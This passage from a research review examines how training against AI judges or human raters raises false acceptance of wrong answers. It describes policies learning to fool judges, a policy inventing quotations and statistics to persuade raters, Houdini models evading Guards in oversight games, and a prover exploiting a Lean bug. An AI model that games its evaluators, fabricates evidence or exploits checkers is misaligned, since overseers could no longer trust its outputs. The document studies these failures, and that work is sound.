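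Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran such an experiment with small models. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". At each training step, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training reinforced the solutions that scored above the average for their problem. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps, and Wang did two to four runs for each of 12 pairs of policy and judge.

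Some judges output "Yes" more readily than others, so before training Wang set a cutoff for each pair at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. Any answer that scored above the cutoff counted as accepted. Wang then calculated the rise in the false acceptance rate as a share of the distance from its starting value to 100%. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 22% to 54%, which is 41% of that distance. In the table, "onset" is the typical step at which a pair's rate had covered 30% of the distance, and the later rate is an average over steps 101 to 150.

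| Judge | 0.5B policy: false acceptance | 0.5B policy: onset | 1.5B policy: false acceptance | 1.5B policy: onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 14 | 56% → 98% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 17 | 36% → 78% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 49 | 22% → 54% | 45 |
| Llama 3B | 45% → 91% | 19 | 54% → 91% | 34 |
| Llama 8B | 28% → 76% | 23 | | |
| OLMo 1B | 43% → 99% | 13 | | |
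| OLMo 7B | 27% → 89% | 17 | | |
| Qwen3 0.6B | | | 55% → 99% | 18 |

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one accepted by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Accuracy on held-out problems didn't rise by more than 4 points for any pair. It fell from 33% to 2% for the small policy trained against the OLMo 1B judge, which came to accept almost everything the policy wrote.

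In the table, the larger policy's wrong answers had a higher false acceptance rate before training with all four judges that evaluated both policies, by 6 to 11 points. After 100 steps, the larger policy's rate was higher with one judge and lower or about the same with the other three. Training changed the rates much more than tripling the policy's size did.

The main test of the gap explanation used pairs that Wang chose before running them. The 0.5-billion policy was paired with a judge 6.3 times its size, and the 1.5-billion policy with one 4.9 times its size. If the judge's lead over the policy were what mattered, the small policy should have found it at least as hard to get wrong answers accepted. Instead, it reached the halfway point to 100% false acceptance 3.5 times sooner and ended up covering 82% of the distance, against 41% for the larger policy. A second such comparison gave the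 same result. In all three judge families, including Qwen, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer errors.

Across all 12 pairs, Wang compared the final level of false acceptance with how well each judge could rank a correct answer above a wrong one before training. Better judges ended with lower levels (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Wang concludes that the severity of the problem tracks the judge's ability and that the gap between judge and policy did not determine how fast the problem developed, but also that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The measure of the judge's ability also uses the policy's own answers, so it partly reflects the policy.

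Wang also tried to predict how judges would fare before training against them. Wang applied a written rule to the first eight pairs to select a predictor, which was based on how the judge's raw score relates to correctness. Wang then stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the prediction formula, so that any change to it would be detectable, and trained against three new judges without looking at the results along the way. The selected predictor was right on two of the three comparisons between judges. The judge's simple ranking ability, which had looked like a worse predictor on the first eight pairs, was right on all three. That is also weak evidence, because a random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six.

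Parameter counts were a poor measure of evaluator strength across families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at false acceptance rates of 47%, 76% and 89% with the same small policy. An experiment that varies the evaluator should therefore use several sizes within a family and measure each evaluator's ability directly.

The experiment provides little evidence about evaluators weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for overseeing advanced models. Only the Qwen3 judge had fewer parameters than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%). Kenton and colleagues trained policies against a weaker judge and, as Wang reports, found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster. Wang's study also covers only one easy task, with judges that answer in a single word without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript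 under Wang's direction, and no other group has yet replicated the results.

The results of the study's first stage also depended on the measure. The judge alone seemed to explain the pace when Wang counted steps, but both the policy and the judge contributed when Wang used KL divergence. Wang chose steps before the second stage.

### Oversight as a game between two models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested a larger set of models against each other in four games, without training any of them. In each game, one model, the Guard, tries to catch another, the Houdini. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. They gave each model an Elo rating, as used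 in chess, for each role. A player rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to win about ten times as often as it loses. They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

Engels and colleagues estimate that when Houdini is 400 general points above the Guard, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks sides at random would be right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The researchers extended straight lines fitted to the ratings and assumed the best possible number of intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next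 overseer.

The fitted lines bear directly on the identification problem. Let g be the Guard's general rating and Δ the Houdini's lead over it. If skill at a game rises by m_G points per general point for Guards and by m_H for Houdinis, the Guard's advantage in a single match is

constant + (m_G − m_H) × g − m_H × Δ

The gap alone determines the outcome only when the two slopes are equal, and they were not equal in these games. In Debate and Wargames, m_H was close to zero, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the Guard's ability. This resembles Wang's finding that the judge matters more than the gap, though Engels and colleagues asked their models to deceive instead of training them to win approval.

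In Backdoor Code, skill rose faster with capability for Houdinis than for Guards. Smarter Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The share of working backdoors that escaped detection, which is the equivalent of the false acceptance rate, stayed roughly flat. Counting only the Houdinis' wins would therefore wrongly suggest that deception improved with capability.

### What it takes to keep an evaluator fixed

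An AI judge stays the same only if everything that produces its verdicts does. This includes the exact model version, the wording and format of the prompt, the sampling settings, any shortening of long outputs and the cutoff for acceptance. Wang published the judge's prompt, the 1,500-character limit on solutions and the exact revisions of some of the models. Hosted models are harder to pin down. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games over two months in 2025 and acknowledge that providers may have updated some models during that time, including one that they accessed under a name ending in "latest". They doubted that this affected the results much. Another model became unavailable before they could use it in Debate. Open-weight judges avoid both problems, since the experimenter can keep a copy. With a hosted judge, the experimenter should request a dated version and have it judge the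 same few hundred old outputs at the start, middle and end of the study. If its verdicts change by more than they do when it judges the same outputs twice in one day, the judge has changed. (Some pipelines deliberately retrain the evaluator alongside the policy, which is a different experiment and comes up in a later section.)

The cutoff can also undermine a comparison. Wang calibrated it separately for each pair of policy and judge, which equalized how often the judge wrongly rejected the two policies' answers at the start. But the same judge then applied different standards to the two policies, so the evaluator changed along with the policy. When Wang instead used one cutoff per judge, the larger policy's lead in getting errors past the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was much wider. A study of false acceptance under a fixed evaluator should use the common cutoff for its main result and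 report the calibrated version beside it.

Human raters cannot be held constant, so the experimenter must ensure that any change in them affects all policies equally. If raters judge the weak policy in March and the strong one in May, practice, boredom or the arrival of a new rater could account for any difference in the results. Every session should therefore mix outputs from all policies in random order, within a single period of data collection.

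Raters also should not know which policy wrote an output, and removing the model's name may not be enough. During training, one of Wang's policies almost stopped using the "####" marker it had learned to put before its final answer. A rater who noticed such a habit could soon tell trained outputs from untrained ones. Reformatting all outputs uniformly would hide the clue, but it might also remove part of the effect, since formatting can make an error more convincing. In one of Wang's runs, the judge accepted wrong answers more often in the new format than in the old one. A better approach is to leave the outputs intact and ask raters at the end to guess which of them came from the same policy, counting the blinding as successful if they do no better than chance.

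Each rater should see a question only once, because working through one answer to it makes errors in the next easier to spot. This sets a minimum size for the rater pool. Three model sizes with four checkpoints each produce 12 outputs per question, so comparing them all takes 12 raters, or 24 if a second rater judges each output with critiques.

To check whether raters are learning, the experimenter can set aside outputs with known gold labels from a policy outside the study and mix a few at random into every session, never showing a rater the same one twice. If false acceptance on these outputs falls between the first sessions and the last, raters are improving. Telling them whether their verdicts were right would speed this up. If raters leave or join partway through, the experimenter should repeat the comparison between policies using only those who stayed for the whole study.

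## Checking that the policy could have learned to be right

Even when the evaluator stays fixed, false acceptance can rise after training because the policy could not have learned to be right. If the policy's input does not contain the answer, or the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can reinforce little except persuasiveness. The result is then weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to supply the information a task needs. The best-known study of false acceptance with human raters, by Wen and colleagues, has this problem in at least part of its design.

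### What the human study did

Besides the programming exercises, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct choice for each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one of the two and argue for it. The programming exercises came from the APPS benchmark and had an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

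The two policies, versions of Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder, each had about 7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate example answers and then trained against a proxy reward. QuALITY had two such rewards, each used to train a separate policy. A task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one imitated the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For APPS, the reward was the pair of simple tests described earlier.

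The QuALITY raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students rated the programs and had ten minutes for each. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had started with 45 QuALITY raters and 20 program raters, but dropped those who agreed with everything, worked carelessly or seemed to paste in text from ChatGPT, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than typical ones. Raters used a five-step scale to give their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance.

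Each dataset contributed 250 questions. On 200 of them, the versions of the model before and after training were either both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. The false acceptance rates use only questions that both versions got wrong, so each rate is calculated from roughly 100 questions.

| Setting | False acceptance rate | Raters' overall error rate | Change in approval | Raters who made more errors |
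|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points | 71% (p = 0.003) |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points | 76% (p = 0.003) |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points | 90% (p = 0.049) |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. The p-values come from a test of whether individual raters' overall error rates rose, so they do not apply directly to the false acceptance rates. They account for differences between raters but not between training runs.

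The paper's four headline measures do not include how often raters rejected correct answers, but we can estimate the change from the other figures. About half of the QuALITY answers seem to have been correct both before and after training. If so, the change in acceptance of correct answers equals the change in approval minus the change in the raters' error rate. For the task-specific reward, that is 6.0 − 15.6 = −9.6, so raters accepted about 10 points fewer correct answers while accepting many more wrong ones. For the general reward, it is 9.4 − 7.4 = 2.0, a rise of 2 points. The raters had therefore become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more lenient.

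Wen and colleagues checked whether raters had tried less hard with the trained policy's outputs. On QuALITY, raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

They also ran a control that rewarded the policy only for picking the right answer or passing every unit test, and raters judged its outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. This supports the view that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase in false acceptance. For QuALITY, though, the control also removed the policy's incentive to argue well, and raters often found its arguments unconvincing and answered "not sure". An unsure verdict counts as non-acceptance, so weak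 arguments may explain part of the smaller rise in false acceptance.

One QuALITY question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The policy chose the wrong answer both before and after training. Before training, it gave a general argument about publishers' costs. After training, it invented quotations full of figures, including a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy, and a rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Inventing evidence looks like a trick the policy learned in order to fool people, but it may also be about the best a policy can do without seeing the passage.

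### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to extend Wen and colleagues' study to AI feedback. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they describe first re-running the study's code on QuALITY with the general reward. The proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Before this training, the starting model released by Wen and colleagues already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

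The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o's answer was no for 86 to 88% of questions. It answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its judgment is reasonably credible, although requiring the text to be unambiguous is a strict standard.

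The reward models saw the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so an invented quotation could receive as high a reward as a real one. (A table of training data in the original paper lists these inputs, but the text doesn't mention that the story is missing.) If a story explained on its tenth page why a character left home, the policy had seen only the first page and the reward model had seen none of it.

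Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy reward. Their training curve, however, shows a rise from 36% to 70%. Because 36% is well below chance for two options, the policy was probably leaving many answers unfinished early on. Some of the rise may therefore come from learning the format.

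Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, because realistic human evaluation involves truncation and limited information. Wen added that the human judges in the earlier work the paper drew on had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other sources of information to check an argument against.

The reply partly justifies the design of the reward. A rater who skims a long document is worth simulating, and a reward model that never sees the document is an extreme version of such a rater. But the reply doesn't justify shortening the policy's own copy of the story, because that copy isn't part of the evaluator. Shortening it removed the policy's option of being right on most questions, so on those questions the policy never faced the choice between being right and being persuasive that the study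 was supposed to test.

### The limits of the critique

Chandna and colleagues retrained policies in only one of the three settings and collected no new human ratings. They also ran a comparison that fits badly with part of their own explanation. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Together with their other runs, this fills three of four possible cells:

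| | Shortened stories | Full stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy reaches 72%, no reward hacking |

The bottom row shows that the full story greatly affected accuracy. The left column shows that reward hacking disappeared while the stories were still short, so changing the model or prompts was enough to remove it. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, but this comparison doesn't support such a strong claim. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. The prompts may matter more than they appear to, because they describe a checker that marks quotations found word for word in the story and tell the reward model not to trust the rest. If that checker was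 still running when the stories were short, it alone would have reduced the reward for fabrication.

The conclusion also depends on how hacking is defined. For this comparison, Chandna and colleagues defined it as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy. A policy whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more convincing would not count as hacking, yet raters might accept far more of its errors. The repaired policy could have the same problem, because it still got 28% of its answers wrong and nobody showed those answers to raters. As in the earlier selection example, false acceptance can rise steeply while correctness improves.

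The human ratings still show that people who had the whole passage accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the critique undermines the explanation for that increase, and with it the claim that standard RLHF would produce increases of this size. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably inflated, though they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

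I would put more weight on the APPS result than on the two from QuALITY. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, but this affected only about a third of them, and the reward came from running the program, so it contained real information about correctness. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense code that is harder to read, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that the trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. However, the APPS result rests on ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

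Even if all three results were sound, the study would support only the claim that training on a flawed reward sometimes makes errors harder for people to catch. Each setting was measured only before and after training, at one model size, and no rater had AI assistance. The results therefore can't show how false acceptance grows with policy strength or whether AI critiques would remain effective as policies get stronger.

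### Checks to run before paying raters

Before Wen and colleagues collected 150 hours of human ratings, several low-effort checks could have exposed the problems on QuALITY. Any similar experiment should include these checks.

To check that the policy can answer from its input, the experimenter should save the exact text that reaches it, after any shortening, and have a person or a strong model answer a sample of questions from that text. For APPS, Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each problem description and checked whether it was still there after shortening. The experimenter should also check the output limit, because a policy that can write only 384 tokens cannot submit a correct program that needs 600.

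Before training starts, the experimenter should check how well the reward model distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. For each of a few hundred questions, the experimenter takes one correct and one wrong output from the starting policy and counts how often the reward model scores the correct one higher. A result near 50% means that the reward carries almost no information about correctness. A second test replaces the source document with an unrelated one. If the scores barely change, the reward model is not using the document. The reward need not be perfect, because its flaws are part of what the experiment studies.

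**Does the policy give the same answer to everything?** Accuracy alone will not reveal this, because if "B" is correct for half of the questions, a policy that always answers "B" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random. A quick count of how often the policy picks each letter will reveal it. The experimenter can also swap the two options and see whether the policy picks the same content or the same letter. The habit can also affect the ratings. If both versions of the policy nearly always answer "B", then "A" is correct for almost all of the questions that both get wrong, and a rater who notices the habit can exploit it.

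**Does training on gold labels raise accuracy?** Training the policy on gold labels tests the whole setup at once. If the policy cannot improve even when the reward is correctness itself, the experimenter can learn nothing about a proxy reward from the policy's failure to improve under it. Wen and colleagues ran this control, and correctness did improve, which they took as a sign that their implementation worked. However, accuracy can rise even when the policy has no way to answer most of the questions. If 88% of questions are unanswerable and the policy guesses right on half of those, perfect performance on the rest gives an accuracy of 12% + 44% = 56%. Training could then raise accuracy from 50% to 56% and look like a success. The experimenter should therefore compare the result with the accuracy a competent reader achieves from the complete material.

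Only the gold-label control needs much compute. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full stories took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors. The control is still worth running because its result affects how the human ratings should be interpreted.

An experiment that fails these checks may still be worth running. Developers may one day train policies on questions that the policies cannot answer, and it would be useful to know what training on approval does in that case. The researchers would have to present the result as applying to tasks beyond the policy's ability.

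### Changing only the reward

The gold-label control is much more informative when the experimenter trains two groups of policies that differ only in their reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) does this with short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Zhang rewarded one group for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per exercise, which let some wrong programs through. The other group was rewarded for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per exercise. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five matched random seeds. Zhang then used the larger set of tests to score both groups on 292 exercises not used in training.

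Before the training runs, Zhang registered the main comparison and set 1.5 percentage points as the margin for a meaningful loss. The group with the better tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75. Both groups improved on the starting model. However, the group trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 points more reward without a matching advantage on new exercises, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have overestimated that group's progress.

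The policies also did not come to rely more on gaps in the tests. Of the programs that the weak tests accepted, 14.5% failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs and judged 47.6% to be truly wrong (interval 36% to 61%). Most of the rest pointed to problems with the tests rather than the programs, a kind of gold-label error that the next section discusses. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors that Zhang checked, the accepted programs from untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as those from the trained policies. Training seems to have selected existing errors rather than taught new ones.

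Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed broadly the same pattern. In longer runs of 800 steps, Zhang again found no growth in either. For the Llama model this is weak evidence, because more than half the time the test would have missed a rise of about four points.

Why does this look so different from the APPS result, where the reward also consisted of a few simple tests? One reason may be that Zhang measured correctness and Wen and colleagues measured what people believed. Training could leave the number of wrong programs almost unchanged while making them harder to read, and no human rater saw Zhang's programs. Zhang also tracked wrong programs as a share of accepted ones, and that share can stay flat while the false acceptance rate rises, as it did in the selection example. And the exercises were short and the models small, so Zhang makes no claim about larger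 models or longer tasks. (Language models wrote much of the code and the text of the paper, with Zhang making the final decisions.)

Before training, Zhang also drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the larger set. The results predicted on which exercises wrong programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On exercises that this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on exercises where it found no problem. An experimenter can do the same with a sample of gold labels and any evaluator that takes few resources to run, then repair the worst questions or analyze them separately.

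A study of false acceptance can then show raters the outputs of both groups. If raters accept more errors from the policies trained on the flawed reward than from those trained on the better one, the flaw in the reward is the likely cause. If false acceptance rises equally in both groups, the cause is something they share, such as the training procedure, the length limits or the disappearance of obvious errors as the policies improve.

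## Choosing gold labels and measuring their errors

Only about half of the programs that passed Zhang's weak tests but failed the larger test set were actually wrong. An experimenter who used the larger set as the gold label would have counted about twice as many accepted errors as there were.

Wrongly failing correct outputs distorts the measured false acceptance rate more as the policy improves, because a better policy produces fewer real errors and more correct outputs that can be mislabeled. Suppose the gold label wrongly fails 3% of correct outputs and never passes a wrong one. The evaluator accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, whichever policy wrote them, so the true false acceptance rate is always 30%.

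A policy that is 40% correct produces 600 wrong outputs out of 1,000, and the evaluator accepts 180 of them. The gold label also marks 12 of the 400 correct outputs as wrong, and the evaluator accepts about 11 of those, so the measured rate is 191 out of 612, or 31%. A policy that is 95% correct produces 50 wrong outputs, and the evaluator accepts 15 of them. But the gold label also marks about 29 correct outputs as wrong, and the evaluator accepts about 26 of those, so the measured rate is 41 out of 79, or 52%.

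| Policy's correct outputs | Correct outputs among those the gold label fails | Measured false acceptance | True false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 31% | 30% |
| 80% | 11% | 36% | 30% |
| 95% | 36% | 52% | 30% |
| 99% | 75% | 75% | 30% |

On a chart, this would look like a policy learning to fool its evaluator. The same label errors can also make assistance seem to help less as policies get stronger. Suppose raters with critiques accept 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, a true gain of 10 points at every policy strength. The measured gain is 9.7 points for the policy that is 40% correct and 4.6 points for the one that is 95% correct.

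### Correcting for known label errors

An experimenter who knows how often the gold label fails correct outputs can undo the distortion. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, H the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts, and F the true false acceptance rate. The gold label wrongly fails a share a of correct outputs and wrongly passes a share b of wrong ones. Assume that, among correct outputs and among wrong ones, the gold label's mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's verdicts. Three shares of all outputs are then directly observable:

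failed by the gold label: f = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

accepted by the evaluator: A = p × H + (1 − p) × F

both: x = a × p × H + (1 − b) × (1 − p) × F

The measured rate is x/f. Subtracting a × A from x leaves (1 − a − b)(1 − p)F, and subtracting a from f leaves (1 − a − b)(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

F = (x − a × A) / (f − a)

The share b cancels out because the gold label misses wrong outputs at random, so the ones it catches are a representative sample of all wrong outputs. For the 95% policy, x is 4.07%, A is 87% and f is 7.85%, and the formula gives 30%.

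The correction becomes unstable when f is close to a, that is, when label errors could account for most of the failures. If the experimenter believes that a is 2% when it is really 3%, the corrected rate for the 95% policy is 40%. At 4% it is 15%, and at 5% it is negative. For the 40% policy, changing a from 2% to 4% moves the result by less than one point. Estimating a 3% error rate to within one point takes about 1,100 outputs that someone has independently confirmed to be correct. The experimenter should repeat the calculation at both ends of the plausible range for a and drop any conclusion that does not hold at both.

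It isn't safe to estimate a on one policy and apply it to another. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault in the automatic grader for one very hard mathematics problem. The fault affected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. No other model had solved the problem, so the fault lowered only the strongest models' scores.

### How common label errors are

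Recent audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that 3% is optimistic. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to check whether a model's code change solves each one. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and discarding the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem.

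In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. A rater who approved that solution would be right, but the experiment would record a false acceptance. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

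The audit covered problems on which a strong model struggled, so its rate of faulty problems doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But most of a strong policy's "wrong" outputs come from those problems. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and the audit found about 82 faulty problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation later that year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

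Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept wrong work. The engineers chose weak test coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure of 4.1%. The best model had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If about 30% of tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, either because the tests were weak or because it guessed or remembered what they required.

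FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, arranged early second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. It later assumed an error rate of 10% and called this conservative (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42% (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

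Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher after the correction but their ranking stayed similar. A benchmark with many label errors can therefore still rank models fairly well. A study of false acceptance is much more sensitive to label errors, because it uses only the outputs that the labels mark wrong.

### Comparing the sources of gold labels

| Source | Cost | Likely label errors | What a strong policy can do |
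|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Low once the tests exist | Failing correct work over unstated details, passing incomplete work | Recall or look up the expected solution |
| Answer keys | Very low per output | Wrong or incomplete answers in the key | Memorize the key, or reach the right answer by bad reasoning |
| Formal proofs | Often very high | A formal statement that differs from the original question | Exploit faults in the statement or the checker |
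| Experts without a time limit | High for every output | Missing subtle errors | Convince the experts too |
| Full information for labelers, less for raters | Low | The same as for the underlying labels | Invent evidence that raters cannot check |
| Deliberately inserted errors | Moderate | Edits that leave the output correct, or other errors nobody noticed | Nothing, because the errors are not its own |
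| Larger reward model or AI judge | Low | Biases that may change with the policy | Find outputs that fool both models |

Hidden tests work only if models have not seen the tests or their solutions. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that some models copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories.

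A valid formal proof can still give a wrong gold label, because the formal statement it proves may differ from the question a person asked. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*). A problem about positive integers changes if its translation also allows zero. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0, which can change a formula without raising an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, including several versions of the same benchmarks, and found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as theorems with a counterexample. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 unprovable statements in a benchmark of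 488, or 3.3%.

Models can also get past the checking software. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug in Lean that let a search command report success when the kernel had not verified the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug and released a stricter checker.

Formal proofs have a more basic weakness for measuring false acceptance, which requires trustworthy labels for wrong outputs. Lean supplies those labels only where someone can formally prove that the policy's claim is false. A proof that passes Lean is very probably correct, but one that nobody has managed to formalize isn't necessarily wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

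Experts without a time limit can judge almost anything, including whether the reasoning behind a right answer is sound. Their error rate is hard to measure because there is usually nothing better to compare them with, but the audits give some indication. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed dozens of faults. Epoch AI's second reviews found an error rate about an eighth of the one found by the later AI-assisted review. These experts were checking questions and tests rather than a policy's outputs, but experts judging outputs seem likely to miss similar things.

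The next two sources in the table keep costs down because their labels are easy to obtain. An experimenter can show raters only part of a document and labelers all of it, which makes the raters weaker than the labelers without requiring rare expertise. The results then apply most directly to evaluators who lack information, since a rater who has the whole document but can't understand it may make different mistakes.

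To insert an error, someone breaks a correct output, as contractors did with code for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model described in the next section. The experimenter then knows where the error is, provided that the original was correct and the edit really broke it. But inserted errors don't become harder to spot as the policy trains, so they can't show whether training on approval makes the policy's own errors more convincing. They are more useful as a constant reference for checking whether the evaluator has changed during the study.

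A larger reward model can label large numbers of outputs. Gao and colleagues used one as the ground truth, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to label 300,000 pairs of answers for training much smaller models. This design can show how far optimization drives a policy away from the larger model's preferences. But it treats the larger model's labels as correct by definition, so an answer that model scores highly counts as good even if it is false.

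For most experiments, the best compromise is to label outputs with hidden tests or an answer key and have experts audit some of the labels. Using tests or a key keeps the cost per output low, and the experts can focus on the outputs where a label error would do the most harm.

### AI judges as the gold standard

Many tasks have no tests or answer key, so researchers use a stronger AI judge to check a weaker one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini scored the answers against a list of criteria, and this score was the reward. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded a separate set of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o mini.

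With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions the gold score fell by 21.5 points. (The method in the title, which leaves out a random part of the criteria at each step, reduced the scientific decline to 16.4 points when it dropped about half of them.)

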